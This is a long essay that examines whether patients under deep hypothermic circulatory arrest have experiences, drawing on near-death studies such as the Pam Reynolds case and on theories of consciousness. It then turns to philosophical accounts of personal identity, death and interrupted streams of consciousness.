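Three of the 35 patients had such memories. One remembered being annoyed by Australian voices shouting, and a nurse who tried three times to take blood from his wrist. The nurse told him that this had not happened. Another described someone endlessly repeating the same things, a lot of laughter, and rooms that kept changing, and pointed to the area outside the intensive care room as where it happened. These memories sound like the confusion that often follows heart surgery and that affected 12 of the 101 patients in Mauduit's study.

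The third patient remembered a conversation with God about whether to go to the good place or the bad place. Ross and colleagues consider this a possible "recalled experience of death", their term for a near-death experience. People who report such experiences may describe a feeling of peace, a bright light, leaving the body or meeting dead relatives. The patient's brief account doesn't indicate when the conversation took place, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when such experiences occur.

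Mauduit and colleagues interviewed 67 arrest patients, who remembered nothing, and 34 patients who had aortic surgery without an arrest. They tested both groups with the Greyson scale, a questionnaire with 16 items, each scored from 0 to 2, on which a total of 7 or more counts as a near-death experience. No patient in either group scored 7 or more.

Mauduit and colleagues cite rates of 6 to 12% among people who survive ordinary cardiac arrest. If surgical arrest triggered these experiences as often, and patients remembered them equally well, we would expect four to eight cases among the 67, and the chance of finding none would be less than 2%. So surgical patients either have these experiences less often or forget them more often. Finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so the one possible case among Ross's 35 patients does not contradict this result.

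The result is harder to interpret as evidence about a silent brain, because the cooling was fairly mild and nobody recorded the EEG. The surgical team also kept blood flowing to the brains of 21 of the 67 patients. The other 46 brains probably fell silent soon after the pump stopped, if not before. All 67 received a gram of the barbiturate thiopental shortly before the arrest.

Mario Beauregard and colleagues published an earlier survey in 2012, as a letter titled *Conscious mental activity during a deep hypothermic cardiocirculatory arrest?* According to Ross and colleagues, it covered 70 people who had undergone the operation, and about 9% recalled some mental activity. Some of them described bright lights, the operating room or the staff. The questionnaire was retrospective, and the patients could have seen the room and the staff before the anaesthetic took effect. Mauduit's negative result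 was published four years before the study by Ross and colleagues, who overlook it when they call Beauregard's survey the only other study of consciousness in such patients.

### Pam Reynolds

Pam Reynolds was a 35-year-old singer and songwriter from Atlanta with a giant aneurysm at the base of her brain. The neurosurgeon Robert Spetzler operated on her in Phoenix on 8 August 1991. His team cooled her to 60 °F (about 15.6 °C), stopped her circulation and drained the blood from her head so that the aneurysm would collapse and he could remove it safely. The team monitored her EEG and her brainstem's response to clicks played throughout by small speakers in her ears.

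The cardiologist Michael Sabom interviewed Pam Reynolds in 1994 and made her case famous. The times below come from Sabom's *The Shadow of Death* (2003), Psi Encyclopedia's *Pam Reynolds (Near-Death Experience)*, and *Near death, explained* (2012), a Salon essay adapted from a book by Beauregard.

| Time | In the operating room | What Reynolds reported |
|---|---|---|
| 7:15 am | Staff bring her in awake, then anaesthetise her | A "loss of time" |
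| About 8:40 am | Spetzler starts the bone saw; a surgeon finds that her groin artery is too small | Leaving her body; seeing the saw; hearing a remark about small veins and arteries |
| 10:50 am | The heart-lung machine starts cooling her | |
| 11:05 am | Her heart stops and her EEG goes flat | |
| 11:25 am | The team turns off the machine and drains the blood | |
| About noon | With warm blood flowing again, shocks restart her heart | |
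| Before 2:10 pm | Assistants close the incisions | Hearing the song "Hotel California" |

She also described travelling through something like a tunnel towards a bright light, where she met her grandmother and other dead relatives. They would not let her go further, and her uncle took her back to her body. This part has no row of its own in the table because nothing in it matches an event in the operating room. The Salon essay places it just after 11:25, but nothing she said ties it to that time.

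Retellings have added to the confusion. In *Hallucinatory Near-Death Experiences* (Internet Infidels, 2003), the philosopher Keith Augustine quotes a *Lancet* paper's claim that she made verified observations while her EEG was flat. He points out that her out-of-body experience began about two hours before anyone started to cool her. The operative reports support this timing, because they show that another surgeon was working on the groin arteries while Spetzler was opening the skull.

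The best argument that Reynolds had experiences during the silence depends on the claim that her experience was continuous. According to Psi Encyclopedia, Sabom replied to Augustine that it began with the saw and ended with "Hotel California", so it was under way during the arrest. *Response to "Could Pam Reynolds Hear?"* (2011) likewise argues that parts of it seem to have occurred when no brain activity was possible. Sabom also notes that Reynolds had a second aneurysm repaired nine days later, without an arrest, and reported no near-death experience.

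But an experience can seem continuous without having been so. Patients often wake from an anaesthetic feeling that no time has passed, and Reynolds described losing time as hers took effect. If she had one experience before the arrest and another after it, with nothing in between, she might well have remembered them as one. She had plenty of time for both, since her brain was still active for more than two hours after the saw started, and up to two more hours passed between her heart restarting and her arrival in the recovery room.

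Woerlee (2005), in *An anaesthesiologist examines the Pam Reynolds story Part 2*, proposes a sequence of this kind, in which the saw woke her, the cold then made her unconscious, and the tunnel came as her brain warmed up again. No observation places the tunnel in the rewarming period either, so this is one of several possible histories. The second operation doesn't strongly favour any of them. She had no near-death experience during it, perhaps because there was no arrest, but perhaps because she was less afraid or more deeply anaesthetised.

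Most of the argument about Reynolds has been over whether she could have perceived the operating room by normal means. Sabom thinks she could not have heard the remark about her arteries, because the speakers blocked her ears. A technologist added that tape and gauze had covered them completely. Augustine and Woerlee reply that people wearing earphones can often hear what is going on around them. Augustine cites figures showing that one or two in a thousand patients are aware at some point under general anaesthesia, and that about half of those remember sounds. In *Could Pam Reynolds Hear?* (2011), Woerlee argues that hearing while conscious could explain all four things she accurately reported hearing. The monitors did not indicate that she was awake, which weakens this explanation, though Woerlee says no such monitor is completely reliable.

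Reynolds's description of the saw was partly right. She correctly said that it looked like an electric toothbrush and that its interchangeable blades were in something like a socket wrench case, but she put a groove at the wrong end. Augustine thinks she imagined a dental drill, which looks and sounds similar. Sabom takes the mistake as a sign that she did see the instrument, but imperfectly, since someone describing it from a photograph would have got it right. A single mistake is consistent with either explanation. Another problem is that Sabom didn't interview her until three years later, although Reynolds told her mother about the experience within days and Spetzler confirmed that she soon gave precise details.

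The argument continued in the *Journal of Near-Death Studies*. In *Does Paranormal Perception Occur in Near-Death Experiences?*, Augustine (2007) found the evidence for such perception inadequate. In *Comments on "Does Paranormal Perception Occur in Near-Death Experiences?"*, Greyson (2007) called the critique unsubstantiated speculation but agreed that addressing it would improve the research.

Hearing during light anaesthesia seems to me the likelier explanation.

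Everything she reported that anyone could check happened either at about 8:40, when her brain was warm and active, or after her circulation had returned. Even if she really saw without using her eyes, which would be extraordinary, that would not show that she experienced anything while her brain was silent.

### Why memories are hard to date

A memory doesn't record when an experience happened, so people usually date it by connecting it with something else, such as a conversation they were having or the light outside. An unconscious patient has few such clues and can't rely on their sense of duration instead. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Oliver Sacks debunks near-death and out-of-body experiences, as well as religious “revelations”* (2012), argues that near-death experiences tend to occur as people gradually emerge from a coma. He adds that a complete one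 can take 20 or 30 seconds but seem to last much longer. A patient who remembers a long journey might therefore have experienced all of it in the last half-minute before waking.

A patient can also afterwards build a memory from expectations and general knowledge. *What happens in the brain when we die?* notes that the first AWARE study did not explicitly exclude this.

In ordinary cardiac arrest, an experience could also form soon after the heart stops. *Lapses of the Heart* describes how blood flow can be uneven at that point, with some areas of the brain still receiving blood while others get none, which might allow brief local activity. This is less likely in a patient whose EEG was already flat from cold before the pump stopped, so findings from ordinary cardiac arrest don't transfer easily to surgery.

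The most convincing way to date an experience is to find something in it that happened only during the silence. Ross and colleagues tried to do this with their words and pictures. But a patient can't hear a word unless the signal gets from the ear to the brain, and deep cold blocks that route. Reynolds's brainstem, for example, stopped responding to the clicks in her ears. A dream needs no signal from outside, so the method could miss one even if it lasted throughout the arrest.

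Remembering an experience also requires the brain to store it by changing synapses, which takes energy and working chemistry. A brain at 18 °C without blood has little of either. If a patient did have an experience in that state, it is hard to see how the brain could have recorded it, so we should expect the patient to report nothing on waking. A clear memory is therefore some evidence that the brain was working when the experience occurred.

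Anaesthesia can either prevent an experience or erase the memory of it, and interviewing a patient days later cannot show which happened. Accident victims have usually had no anaesthetic when their hearts stop, but their memories are unreliable too. Neither the Norwegian kayaker who phoned for help from the water nor the Polish man who nodded to his rescuers remembered doing so. A patient's lack of memories is therefore poor evidence that they experienced nothing.

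### What theories of consciousness predict

Interviews can't settle the question, and the answer depends partly on what consciousness is. Theories disagree about that, and some make definite predictions about a silent brain.

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available to memory, speech and decision-making at once. Stanislas Dehaene and others have developed a neural version in which this broadcast is a sudden, sustained burst of activity linking distant areas of the cortex. A brain with a flat EEG almost certainly can't produce such a burst, so on this theory the patient experiences nothing. A few neurons might still be firing, but even a handful of electrodes should detect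 a burst that widespread.

Recurrent processing theory, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, requires only feedback within part of the cortex. When we see something, signals first travel from the early visual areas to later ones. Lamme holds that the experience arises when the later areas send signals back and the two sets of neurons begin to influence each other. Because this can happen without a broadcast to the rest of the cortex, a scalp EEG is less certain to detect it. But the signals still have to cross synapses repeatedly and quickly enough. In rat cortex below 20 °C, synaptic responses were weak and their delays erratic, so a working loop is improbable in deep cold. The theory therefore also predicts no experience, though a flat EEG alone is slightly weaker evidence for that conclusion.

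Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts can do separately. Tononi measures this power with a quantity called Φ (phi). A neuron can contribute to Φ without firing. If neuron A is able to fire but stays quiet, its silence affects neuron B, because B would have behaved differently if A had fired. Tononi and his collaborators infer that a cortex whose neurons were all inactive but able to fire could still support an experience, perhaps one with no particular content. If something made the same neurons unable to fire, the experience would disappear, even though recordings of the brain would look identical in both cases.

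Rat neurons could fire at temperatures as low as 9 or 10 °C, so human neurons can probably fire at 18 °C. Firing alone doesn't meet the theory's requirements, though, because a neuron whose pulses no longer cross its synapses can't affect other neurons. At 18 °C with the pump still running, the synapses are failing but some may work, so Φ would presumably be much lower than normal but not necessarily zero. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, so the theory gives no clear answer.

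More extreme cases are clearer. In the rats at 0 to 1 °C, the neurons could not fire at all, so there should have been no experience. The same probably applies to the patient cooled to 4.2 °C, if the brain was anywhere near as cold as the oesophagus. It would also apply to a brain at any temperature that had too little energy left for its neurons to fire.

If integrated information theory is right, any experience in a silent human brain would be more likely during rewarming than in the coldest part of the operation. Stecker and colleagues found that the cortex began responding to nerve stimulation before bursts returned to the EEG, so for a while it showed no activity of its own but reacted to incoming signals. This is close to the inactive but ready state that Tononi describes. However, a response in one area does not show that the whole cortex could work together, and any remaining anaesthetic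 would have made that less likely.

Interviewing the patient afterward could not confirm this prediction, because a cortex that stayed inactive would store no memory of the experience, and an experience without content would leave the patient little to describe. Critics of the theory have also objected to the general idea that a system can be conscious while doing nothing.

Dualists believe that the mind is more than the physical brain, and some think it can have experiences without the brain. Sabom suggests that near-death experiences may depend on the mind alone. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that the mind is always thinking, even in deep sleep, and that we forget most of it. On that view, Reynolds could have met her grandmother while her brain was drained of blood.

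Dualism does not require this, though. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, has argued that consciousness is not physical but that natural laws connect it to physical processes. If those laws require brain activity, a silent brain produces no experience. A dualist could also believe in a separate soul that needs a working brain to experience anything.

Dualists who think experience continues have to explain why so few patients report it. In the Internet Infidels essay, Augustine asks why near-death experiences are not almost universal after this kind of operation. Dualists can answer that patients forget, but then they have to say where memories are stored. If the mind stores them, it is unclear why brain damage destroys them. If the brain stores them, the mind must somehow record the experience there after the brain has recovered. It would also be puzzling if an ordinary dose of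 propofol, which leaves the brain active, could remove experience while a complete shutdown could not.

This kind of dualism would gain strong support if a patient correctly reported several randomly chosen words that nobody in the room knew and that were played only while the EEG was flat and the brainstem had stopped responding to sound. Neither luck nor ordinary hearing could easily explain such a report. No patient in these studies has given one.

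## Whether the person who wakes is the person who was cooled

Suppose a surgeon cools a patient called Ruth to 18 °C and stops her circulation. Her EEG is flat for 40 minutes, 20 without blood flow and 20 while the team rewarms her, and she experiences nothing in that time. Later she wakes, asks for her husband and remembers how nervous she felt that morning. Nobody on the ward doubts that she is Ruth. Nearly all philosophers would agree, but for different reasons, and some of those reasons cast doubt on whether she existed during the 40 minutes.

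The question about Ruth is whether she still exists at all, which is a question of numerical identity. If a patient comes home short-tempered, her family may say she is a different person, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that this kind of remark assumes she is the one who came home.

### Psychological continuity

In the seventeenth century, John Locke suggested that you are the same person as someone in the past if you can remember that person's experiences. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) objects that he can't remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he surely did. He therefore states a broader version, which he calls the Psychological Criterion.

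Derek Parfit's psychological criterion of personal identity starts from direct connections between a person at one time and a person at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. Connectedness is strong if the number of direct connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so it can link Parfit to himself twenty years earlier even if he remembers few days from that time. Someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched to a second person.

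Parfit distinguishes three views of the right cause. On the narrow view, it must be the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain. On the wide view, it can be any reliable cause, and on the widest view, any cause.

Ruth meets every version of the criterion. Thousands of psychological connections, preserved in her own brain, link the woman who wakes to the woman who signed the consent form. Even if she has lost her memory of the last hour before the anaesthetic, plenty of other connections remain.

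It is less obvious that she existed at minute 20. She had no thoughts then that she could later remember, and a strict memory theory has the same problem with ordinary sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it absurd to conclude that the person dreamlessly asleep in your bed last night was someone else. The usual reply is that a sleeper still has beliefs, and that last night's beliefs help cause this morning's.

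It seems better to treat a belief as something stored than as a readiness to answer questions. You can wake a sleeper and ask what her daughter is called, but someone would have to warm Ruth for most of an hour first. If beliefs were just a readiness to answer, hers would be in a much worse state than the sleeper's. But nobody thinks that a French speaker stops knowing French under a general anaesthetic, and the animal experiments suggest that the brain can store memories through an arrest. On this view Ruth still has most of her psychology at minute 20, when her brain is silent, though she is using none of it.

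### The living organism

Animalists, including leading defenders Eric Olson (1997) and Peter van Inwagen (1990), think that a person is a human animal. In *Do dead bodies pose a problem for biological approaches to personal identity?*, Hershenov (2005) describes animalism as the view that we are essentially organisms and exist for as long as certain life processes continue. On this view, we can exist without any memory, belief or experience. One attraction of the view is that it allows each of us to have once been a fetus with no mind.

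Animalists also argue that a human animal is clearly lying in Ruth's bed and seems to think. If Ruth is something other than this animal, there are two thinkers in the bed with the same thoughts, and it is hard to see how either could know which one she was. The usual objection to animalism involves brain transplants. If surgeons moved Ruth's brain into another body, the patient who woke would remember Ruth's life, but an animalist would normally say that Ruth was the body left behind with an empty skull. Many people find this unbelievable, and animalists generally admit that it counts against their view.

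The flat EEG hardly matters to an animalist, since a life can continue without thought. Ruth's heartbeat and breathing have stopped too, which looks more serious. But her cells are still using energy at about a fifth of the normal rate and keeping themselves intact, so an animalist can say that her life has slowed without ending. An animalist who thought circulation was essential to a human life could not say this about the 20 minutes without it.

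Van Inwagen thinks that an organism's life can persist even when its chemistry has stopped. *Potentiality, Possibility, and the Irreversibility of Death* (Eberl, 2008) quotes him suggesting that a frozen cat's life has been "squeezed into" very small physical processes, such as the movement of electrons, and can expand again when the cat gets enough energy. Eberl replies that the atoms in an old skeleton are active too. Van Inwagen has to answer that the frozen cat is disposed to resume its normal life and the skeleton is not. That is plausible, but the movement of electrons then adds little to the explanation of why the cat's life persists.

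### The same brain, or the same soul

Peter Unger (1990) and Jeff McMahan (2002) hold that a person's survival depends on the brain, which gives a more natural answer to the transplant case. For Unger, roughly, you survive as long as your basic mental capacities keep a continuous physical basis. He denies that you could move to another body by having your mental contents copied into its brain. McMahan proposes that we are embodied minds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains as brains, or parts of brains, that can have a stream of consciousness.

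Ruth's brain stays in her head throughout, and its recovery on warming is good evidence that it never lost the capacity. So on this account too she exists at minute 20. The case would be different if the theory required a working brain. Parfit's Physical Criterion requires enough of the brain to continue to exist to be "the brain of a living person". On that wording, Ruth's existence at minute 20 depends partly on whether she is alive at that point.

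The last main account, held by Richard Swinburne, is that a person is a compound of an immaterial soul and a body. He denies that physical or psychological facts settle whether someone is the same person over time. On his view, Ruth continues to exist if her soul does, whatever her brain is doing and even if the soul experiences nothing during the shutdown.

Eberl gives a more detailed version, based on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, in which the soul organises a body into a living human being. A body that has stopped but can still revive keeps its soul, though the soul is inactive. The soul leaves when the body is no longer organised in a way that could support life. By this standard Ruth keeps her soul throughout.

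Recovery can't confirm any soul theory. If Ruth's soul left at minute 20 and a new one took over a brain full of her memories, the patient would still wake and ask for Ruth's husband. Eberl considers a similar worry about a revived frozen body, and thinks physical and psychological likeness would make it reasonable to presume that the soul is the same. That may be fair, but the soul theorist is then relying on the same evidence as everyone else.

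### Whether a person can stop existing and come back

Someone who thinks a person exists only while some activity continues reaches a different conclusion. David Hume thought of the self as a bundle of perceptions, and at minute 20 Ruth has none. A strict follower of Hume might say that she went out of existence and came back. An animalist who thinks existence requires circulation might say the same, but about a shorter interval.

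Many philosophers think a person or object cannot cease to exist and then exist again. On what Parfit calls the standard view, a red billiard ball is the same ball as last year's white one because an unbroken path through space and time connects them. There was a ball at every point on the path, and its existence at each point was partly caused by its existence just before. If the ball went out of existence for 40 minutes, the path would have a gap, and whatever appeared afterwards would seem to be a new ball that looked the same. By this reasoning, if Ruth ceased to exist, the patient who woke is her duplicate.

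Parfit's example of a possible gap in existence is a gold watch he was given as a boy, which once lay in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. On one view, there was no watch during that month, although every part of it had a continuous history. If so, a thing can stop existing and then exist again, at least in the case of watches. On another view, the watch existed all along, in pieces, so a thing can exist while it isn't working. Either view helps the case that Ruth is the same person when she wakes. She was never taken apart, so she is more like a watch that has stopped, and nobody thinks a stopped watch has ceased to exist.

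An opponent could accept this about watches but deny it of living things. In *The Metaphysical Problem of Intermittent Existence and the Possibility of Resurrection* (2003), Hershenov argues that even a cremated organism could come back into existence, and that the result need not be a duplicate. Merricks reports in *The Resurrection of the Body* that Christian thinkers over the centuries most often explained resurrection by saying that God would gather the small bits of the dead body and reassemble them. Nevitt (2014), in *Survivalism, Corruptionism, and Intermittent Existence in Aquinas*, argues that Aquinas explicitly accepted that a thing could exist, stop existing and exist again.

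A well-known difficulty with reassembly is that it could produce two people who can't both be you. Most of the atoms in your body at the age of ten have since been replaced, so in principle God could rebuild the ten-year-old from the old atoms and the adult from the new ones. Ruth's case avoids this difficulty because her atoms stay where they are, and there is no second set that could equally be her.

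So one can make a fairly good case that a person can stop existing and later exist again, but most philosophers don't need to. Ruth never stops existing if having a psychology includes having stored beliefs, if an organism lasts while it can resume its life, or if a person is a brain with the capacity for consciousness. All of these answers depend on her still having the relevant capacities at minute 20, when she can't breathe, respond or restart her own heart.

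### Whether she was dead

In 2015 doctors resuscitated Benjamin Schreiber, a prisoner serving a life sentence in Iowa. Four years later he argued in court that his sentence had ended when he died. *Cryonics Survival and the Irreversibility of Death* (Blog of the APA, 2024) reports that the court rejected the argument because he was clearly not dead.

Schreiber was exploiting an ambiguity in the word "dead". More (1994), in *The Terminus of the Self*, an essay for a cryonics magazine, distinguishes a car with a loose spark plug, which is dead in the sense that it doesn't work, from a car crushed into a slab of metal, which is dead in the sense that nobody can get it back. At minute 20 Ruth is like the first car. The 1981 American model law on death requires irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Ruth has lost her circulation and breathing,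 and perhaps every function of her brain, but none of them irreversibly.

Tests for brain death can't distinguish temporary from permanent loss of brain function in a cold patient. Doctors check whether the patient is in a coma, has lost reflexes such as the pupils' response to light, and makes no attempt to breathe when they pause the ventilator. These tests show only current brain function, but in a warm, undrugged patient with a known and severe brain injury, doctors can infer that the lost functions will not return. Deep cold can produce the same signs in a brain that will recover, as it did in the 15 Swiss survivors who arrived with fixed, dilated pupils. Doctors therefore have to warm the patient before testing, typically to at least 36 °C, and rule out the effects of sedatives.

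Irreversible loss also differs from permanent loss. A loss is permanent if the function never returns, even if someone could have restored it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the difference matters in organ donation after doctors withdraw life support. Once circulation stops, surgeons wait, usually for five minutes, to make sure it won't restart by itself. Doctors might still be able to restart it, but they have already agreed not to, so they declare the patient dead.

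Now suppose that at minute 20 Ruth's surgeon finds that the artery is beyond repair and decides not to restart the pump. Her loss of function is now permanent, because no one will reverse it, though for a while someone still could. Another patient in the next theatre is in exactly the same physical condition, but her surgeon is about to rewarm her. If permanent loss were enough for death, Ruth would be dead and the other patient would not. It is hard to believe that a surgeon's change of plan could kill someone before it affected her body, though permanence may still be a sensible rule for deciding when to declare death.

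Gilmore makes a similar argument about technology in *What it is to die*. He imagines that he falls into an icy lake in 2020, when doctors have the equipment to revive him, and that his great-grandfather fell into the same lake in 1920, when they did not. Their bodies are atom-for-atom alike from the moment they enter the water until five minutes after they come out. If death depended on what doctors could do at the time, the great-grandfather would have died in the lake and Gilmore would not. Gilmore rejects this because he thinks whether an organism dies depends on what is happening inside it. Eberl's view is open to this objection, since part of his reason for saying that a heart-surgery patient keeps her capacity for life is that doctors can restore it with available techniques.

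The opposite mistake is to deny that something is dead because some future technology could repair it. Gilmore describes a frozen bacterium whose chromosome breaks into several pieces. An extremely advanced machine might be able to mend it, but left to thaw it would decompose, so he says that it died when it was damaged. He doesn't claim to have a full definition of the capacity for life, but he compares an inactive organism that still has it to a car that is switched off, and one that has lost it to a car that is broken. In Ruth's case the loss would presumably be gradual, since Andjus's rats recovered less often the longer they stayed cold, with no single minute at which recovery became impossible.

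If Ruth isn't dead, is she alive? Philosophers disagree about organisms whose activity has stopped completely. Their usual example is the tardigrade, a tiny animal that can dry out and revive in water.

- Steven Luper and van Inwagen count a suspended organism as alive, because it can resume its activity.
- Fred Feldman (1992) holds that it has stopped living but has not died, so it is neither alive nor dead.
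- Jack Wilson (1999) counts it as dead. Eberl says the same of a frozen human body, whose soul he thinks has left.

Gilmore agrees with Feldman that a suspended animal is neither alive nor dead. He argues that to be alive is to be living, and that living seems to be like digesting or breathing, which an animal does only while the process is going on. He admits that this argument is far from conclusive. A toaster is neither alive nor dead, which counters the common reply that everything must be one or the other. Something is dead only if it has died, and a suspended tardigrade has not lost the capacity that it would lose by dying. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, likewise thinks that a frozen person would seem neither alive nor dead.

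Ruth is an easier case than the tardigrade. Gilmore cites a test that can detect metabolism at 0.01% of the normal rate and that found none in dried worms. Ruth's metabolism is about 2,000 times that threshold. Like a diver holding her breath, she takes in no oxygen during the arrest, but her cells are still using what they have. So even on Gilmore's demanding account, she is probably alive. A vitrified human would be a real test of the dispute, since all the chemistry would have stopped.

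Something can also exist without being alive, as Gilmore's suspended tardigrade does on the laboratory bench. An animalist who agreed with him could say that an organism exists while it is either living or able to live. On that view, even a vitrified Ruth would exist without interruption.

### Erased memories and an exact copy

The accounts agree about Ruth because her brain, body and psychology survive together. We have to separate these three to see which of them each account depends on.

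Suppose first that the arrest erases Ruth's memories but leaves her brain otherwise healthy. Parfit notes that most people with amnesia lose their memories of past experiences and some facts about their lives, but still know how to speak or swim. On his criterion someone could survive even complete amnesia, because character, desires and other features can provide enough continuity. But if the cold erased those too, and the woman who woke had to learn everything again, she would not be psychologically continuous with Ruth, and on Parfit's criterion Ruth would not have survived. An animalist would say that Ruth had survived with a terrible injury. McMahan would agree if her brain kept its capacity for consciousness, and a believer in souls would agree if her soul had stayed.

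Bernard Williams (1970) gave a reason to side with the animalist here. If someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, you are afraid. If they add that they will erase your memories first, you don't feel relieved and may feel worse. This suggests we expect to still exist after the erasure. The fear could be a habit we have never had to adjust to such odd cases, but I find the fear hard to dismiss.

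Some real patients fall between Ruth and this imaginary case. The boy who was under the ice in Pennsylvania was relearning simple tasks six months later. Nobody would tell his parents that their son had died and another child had taken his place. A defender of psychological continuity could reply that he may have kept many connections he couldn't yet express. Still, if his survival depended on how many he kept, his parents would have to wait for test results to learn whether he was their son, which seems wrong.

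Now suppose that nothing is erased. While Ruth's brain is silent, a machine records the state of every cell in her body and builds an exact copy in the next bed. Both patients wake and ask for Ruth's husband, and neither can tell from her memories which one she is. In most stories about copying, the original can say that she was awake the whole time, but neither woman can say that here because neither body was having any experience when the machine made the copy.

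| Account | Silent for 40 minutes | Same brain, whole psychology erased | Exact copy, both wake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, normal cause | Ruth persists | Ruth is gone | The original is Ruth |
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause | Ruth persists | Ruth is gone | Neither is Ruth |
| Living organism | Ruth persists | Ruth persists | The original is Ruth |
| Same brain with its capacity for consciousness | Ruth persists | Ruth persists | The original is Ruth |
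| Soul | Ruth persists if the soul does | Ruth persists if the soul does | Whoever has her soul, presumably the original |

Psychological continuity with any reliable cause gives the strangest result. Both women are continuous with Ruth, but she can't be identical to two different people. The rule against branching therefore implies that she is neither, and that making the copy ended her existence without touching her. If the surgeon then failed to rewarm the original, the copy would be the only candidate and would be Ruth. Whether the copy is Ruth would therefore depend on what happens to a different body. On David Lewis's (1976) view, which avoids this problem, two people had shared Ruth's body all along and separated only when the copy was made, but that is also hard to believe.

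### Whether identity is what matters

Puzzles like these led Parfit to suggest that we are wrong to worry about whether we remain the same person. He imagines a scanner that destroys his body on Earth while a machine on Mars builds a replica. He claims this would be about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica is not him.

One argument for this uses division. Each half of the brain can support much of a person's mental life, and some people have survived the loss of one half. Suppose surgeons could transplant each half of Ruth's brain into a different body. On most psychological accounts, she would survive if only one half did. If both did, the rule against branching implies that she would not. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, she has no evident reason to want surgeons to destroy one of the halves. The survival of both can hardly be as bad for her as death.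 Parfit concludes that what she has reason to want is for someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with her, whether or not that person is her.

Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, defend the importance of identity. Parfit describes a case that seems to support them. The scanner fails to destroy his body but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica lives on Mars. The replica promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Parfit admits that this consoles him only a little. He argues that this reaction is mistaken, but most people would share it, and it would take a very good argument to persuade them that their own death hardly matters.

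If Parfit is right, the dispute about minute 20 is less important than it looks. He compares some questions of identity to asking whether people who revive a club after several years have restarted the old club or founded a new one just like it. If the club's rules don't cover this, there may be no answer, and someone who knows what the members did isn't missing any facts. A follower of Parfit could take the same view of whether Ruth existed during the silence. Her brain stayed where it was, fell silent and started working again, and her memories and character survived. Someone who believes in souls would say that this account leaves out the most important fact.

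Ruth can sign the consent form without settling any of this. If the operation goes well, the woman who wakes will have Ruth's brain, body and psychology, and there will be no copy of her.

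## Whether one stream of consciousness can have a gap

Ruth's brain, body and memories all survive the operation, and her family would say this means that Ruth survives too. But a patient in her position could still be afraid of losing consciousness. She might think that her own experience will end for good, and that a new person will wake up with her brain and memories, sincerely believing she is Ruth. If that happened, nobody on the ward would notice, including the new woman.

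### The replacement argument

The argument behind this fear has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For a time during the operation, Ruth has no experience at all.
2. A stream of consciousness ends when experience stops, and any later experience belongs to a new stream.
3. A subject of experience lasts only as long as its stream.
4. Therefore the subject who lay down on the table no longer exists, and a different subject wakes with her memories.

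The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Ruth probably has no experience for a while, although her lack of memories doesn't prove it. The disputed claims are about streams and subjects.

*Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity* (Labukt, 2023) describes a case that shows why people think a subject survives as long as its stream of consciousness continues. You close your eyes and enjoy the taste of chocolate for ten seconds while aliens painlessly replace your memories or give you a new body. It is hard to believe that you are gone by the end, because the enjoyment never paused. If someone were about to torture whoever was tasting the chocolate at the end, you would have reason to be afraid.

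So an unbroken stream seems to be enough to keep a subject in existence, but the replacement argument needs the stronger claim that a subject can't exist without one. The best support for that claim comes from Dainton and Bayne's *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence* (2005). They imagine that you lose all capacity for experience while your body goes on walking and talking as usual, and they suspect that many people would react to this prospect much as they would to imminent death. That seems right, but the loss they imagine is permanent, so their case doesn't tell us what to think about Ruth, who has experiences again when she wakes.

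### Locke, Reid and James on interrupted consciousness

Locke considered the same worry about ordinary sleep in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He accepted that in sound sleep we have no thoughts, or none like our conscious waking thoughts, and that this makes people doubt whether the same thinking substance wakes up. He replied that this doubt has nothing to do with personal identity, because he held that memory makes the person. On his view, a night's sleep no more turns one person into two than a change of clothes does.

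This is unlikely to comfort the frightened patient. Weinberg points out in *The Metaphysical Fact of Consciousness in Locke's Theory of Personal Identity* that Locke thought the same consciousness could continue in a different substance. The patient fears that something else will take over her memories, and Locke would say that whatever took them over would be her. He also says that if Socrates awake does not share the consciousness of Socrates asleep, they are not the same person. This has the odd implication that if Ruth had a dream during the arrest that she could never recall, someone other than Ruth had it.

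Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), argued that only something that exists continuously can have an identity over time. Thoughts and feelings don't exist continuously, because each lasts a moment and is replaced by another. Reid concluded that if a person consisted of consciousness, nobody would be the same person from one moment to the next. He held that the self is the thing that thinks, and that it can go on existing when it isn't thinking. On this view, Ruth can continue to exist even if her stream of consciousness stops.

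Reid's answer works only if the thing that thinks lasts through the shutdown. If that thing is the brain, we know it lasts, because Ruth's brain stays in her head. But Reid believed it was indivisible and immaterial, and no observation could show whether the same immaterial thing was there afterward.

James observed in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that thoughts do not pass from one mind to another. In his example, Peter and Paul fall asleep in the same bed, and when they wake, each reconnects with his own thoughts from before the gap, never the other's. Peter may know that Paul was drowsy last night, but he remembers his own drowsiness with a warmth that this knowledge lacks. *Stream of Consciousness*, an introduction to James's idea, quotes him as saying that the experience after a gap feels like "another part of the same self". James would therefore deny that a pause has to start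 a new stream, since the stream can still feel continuous to the person who has it.

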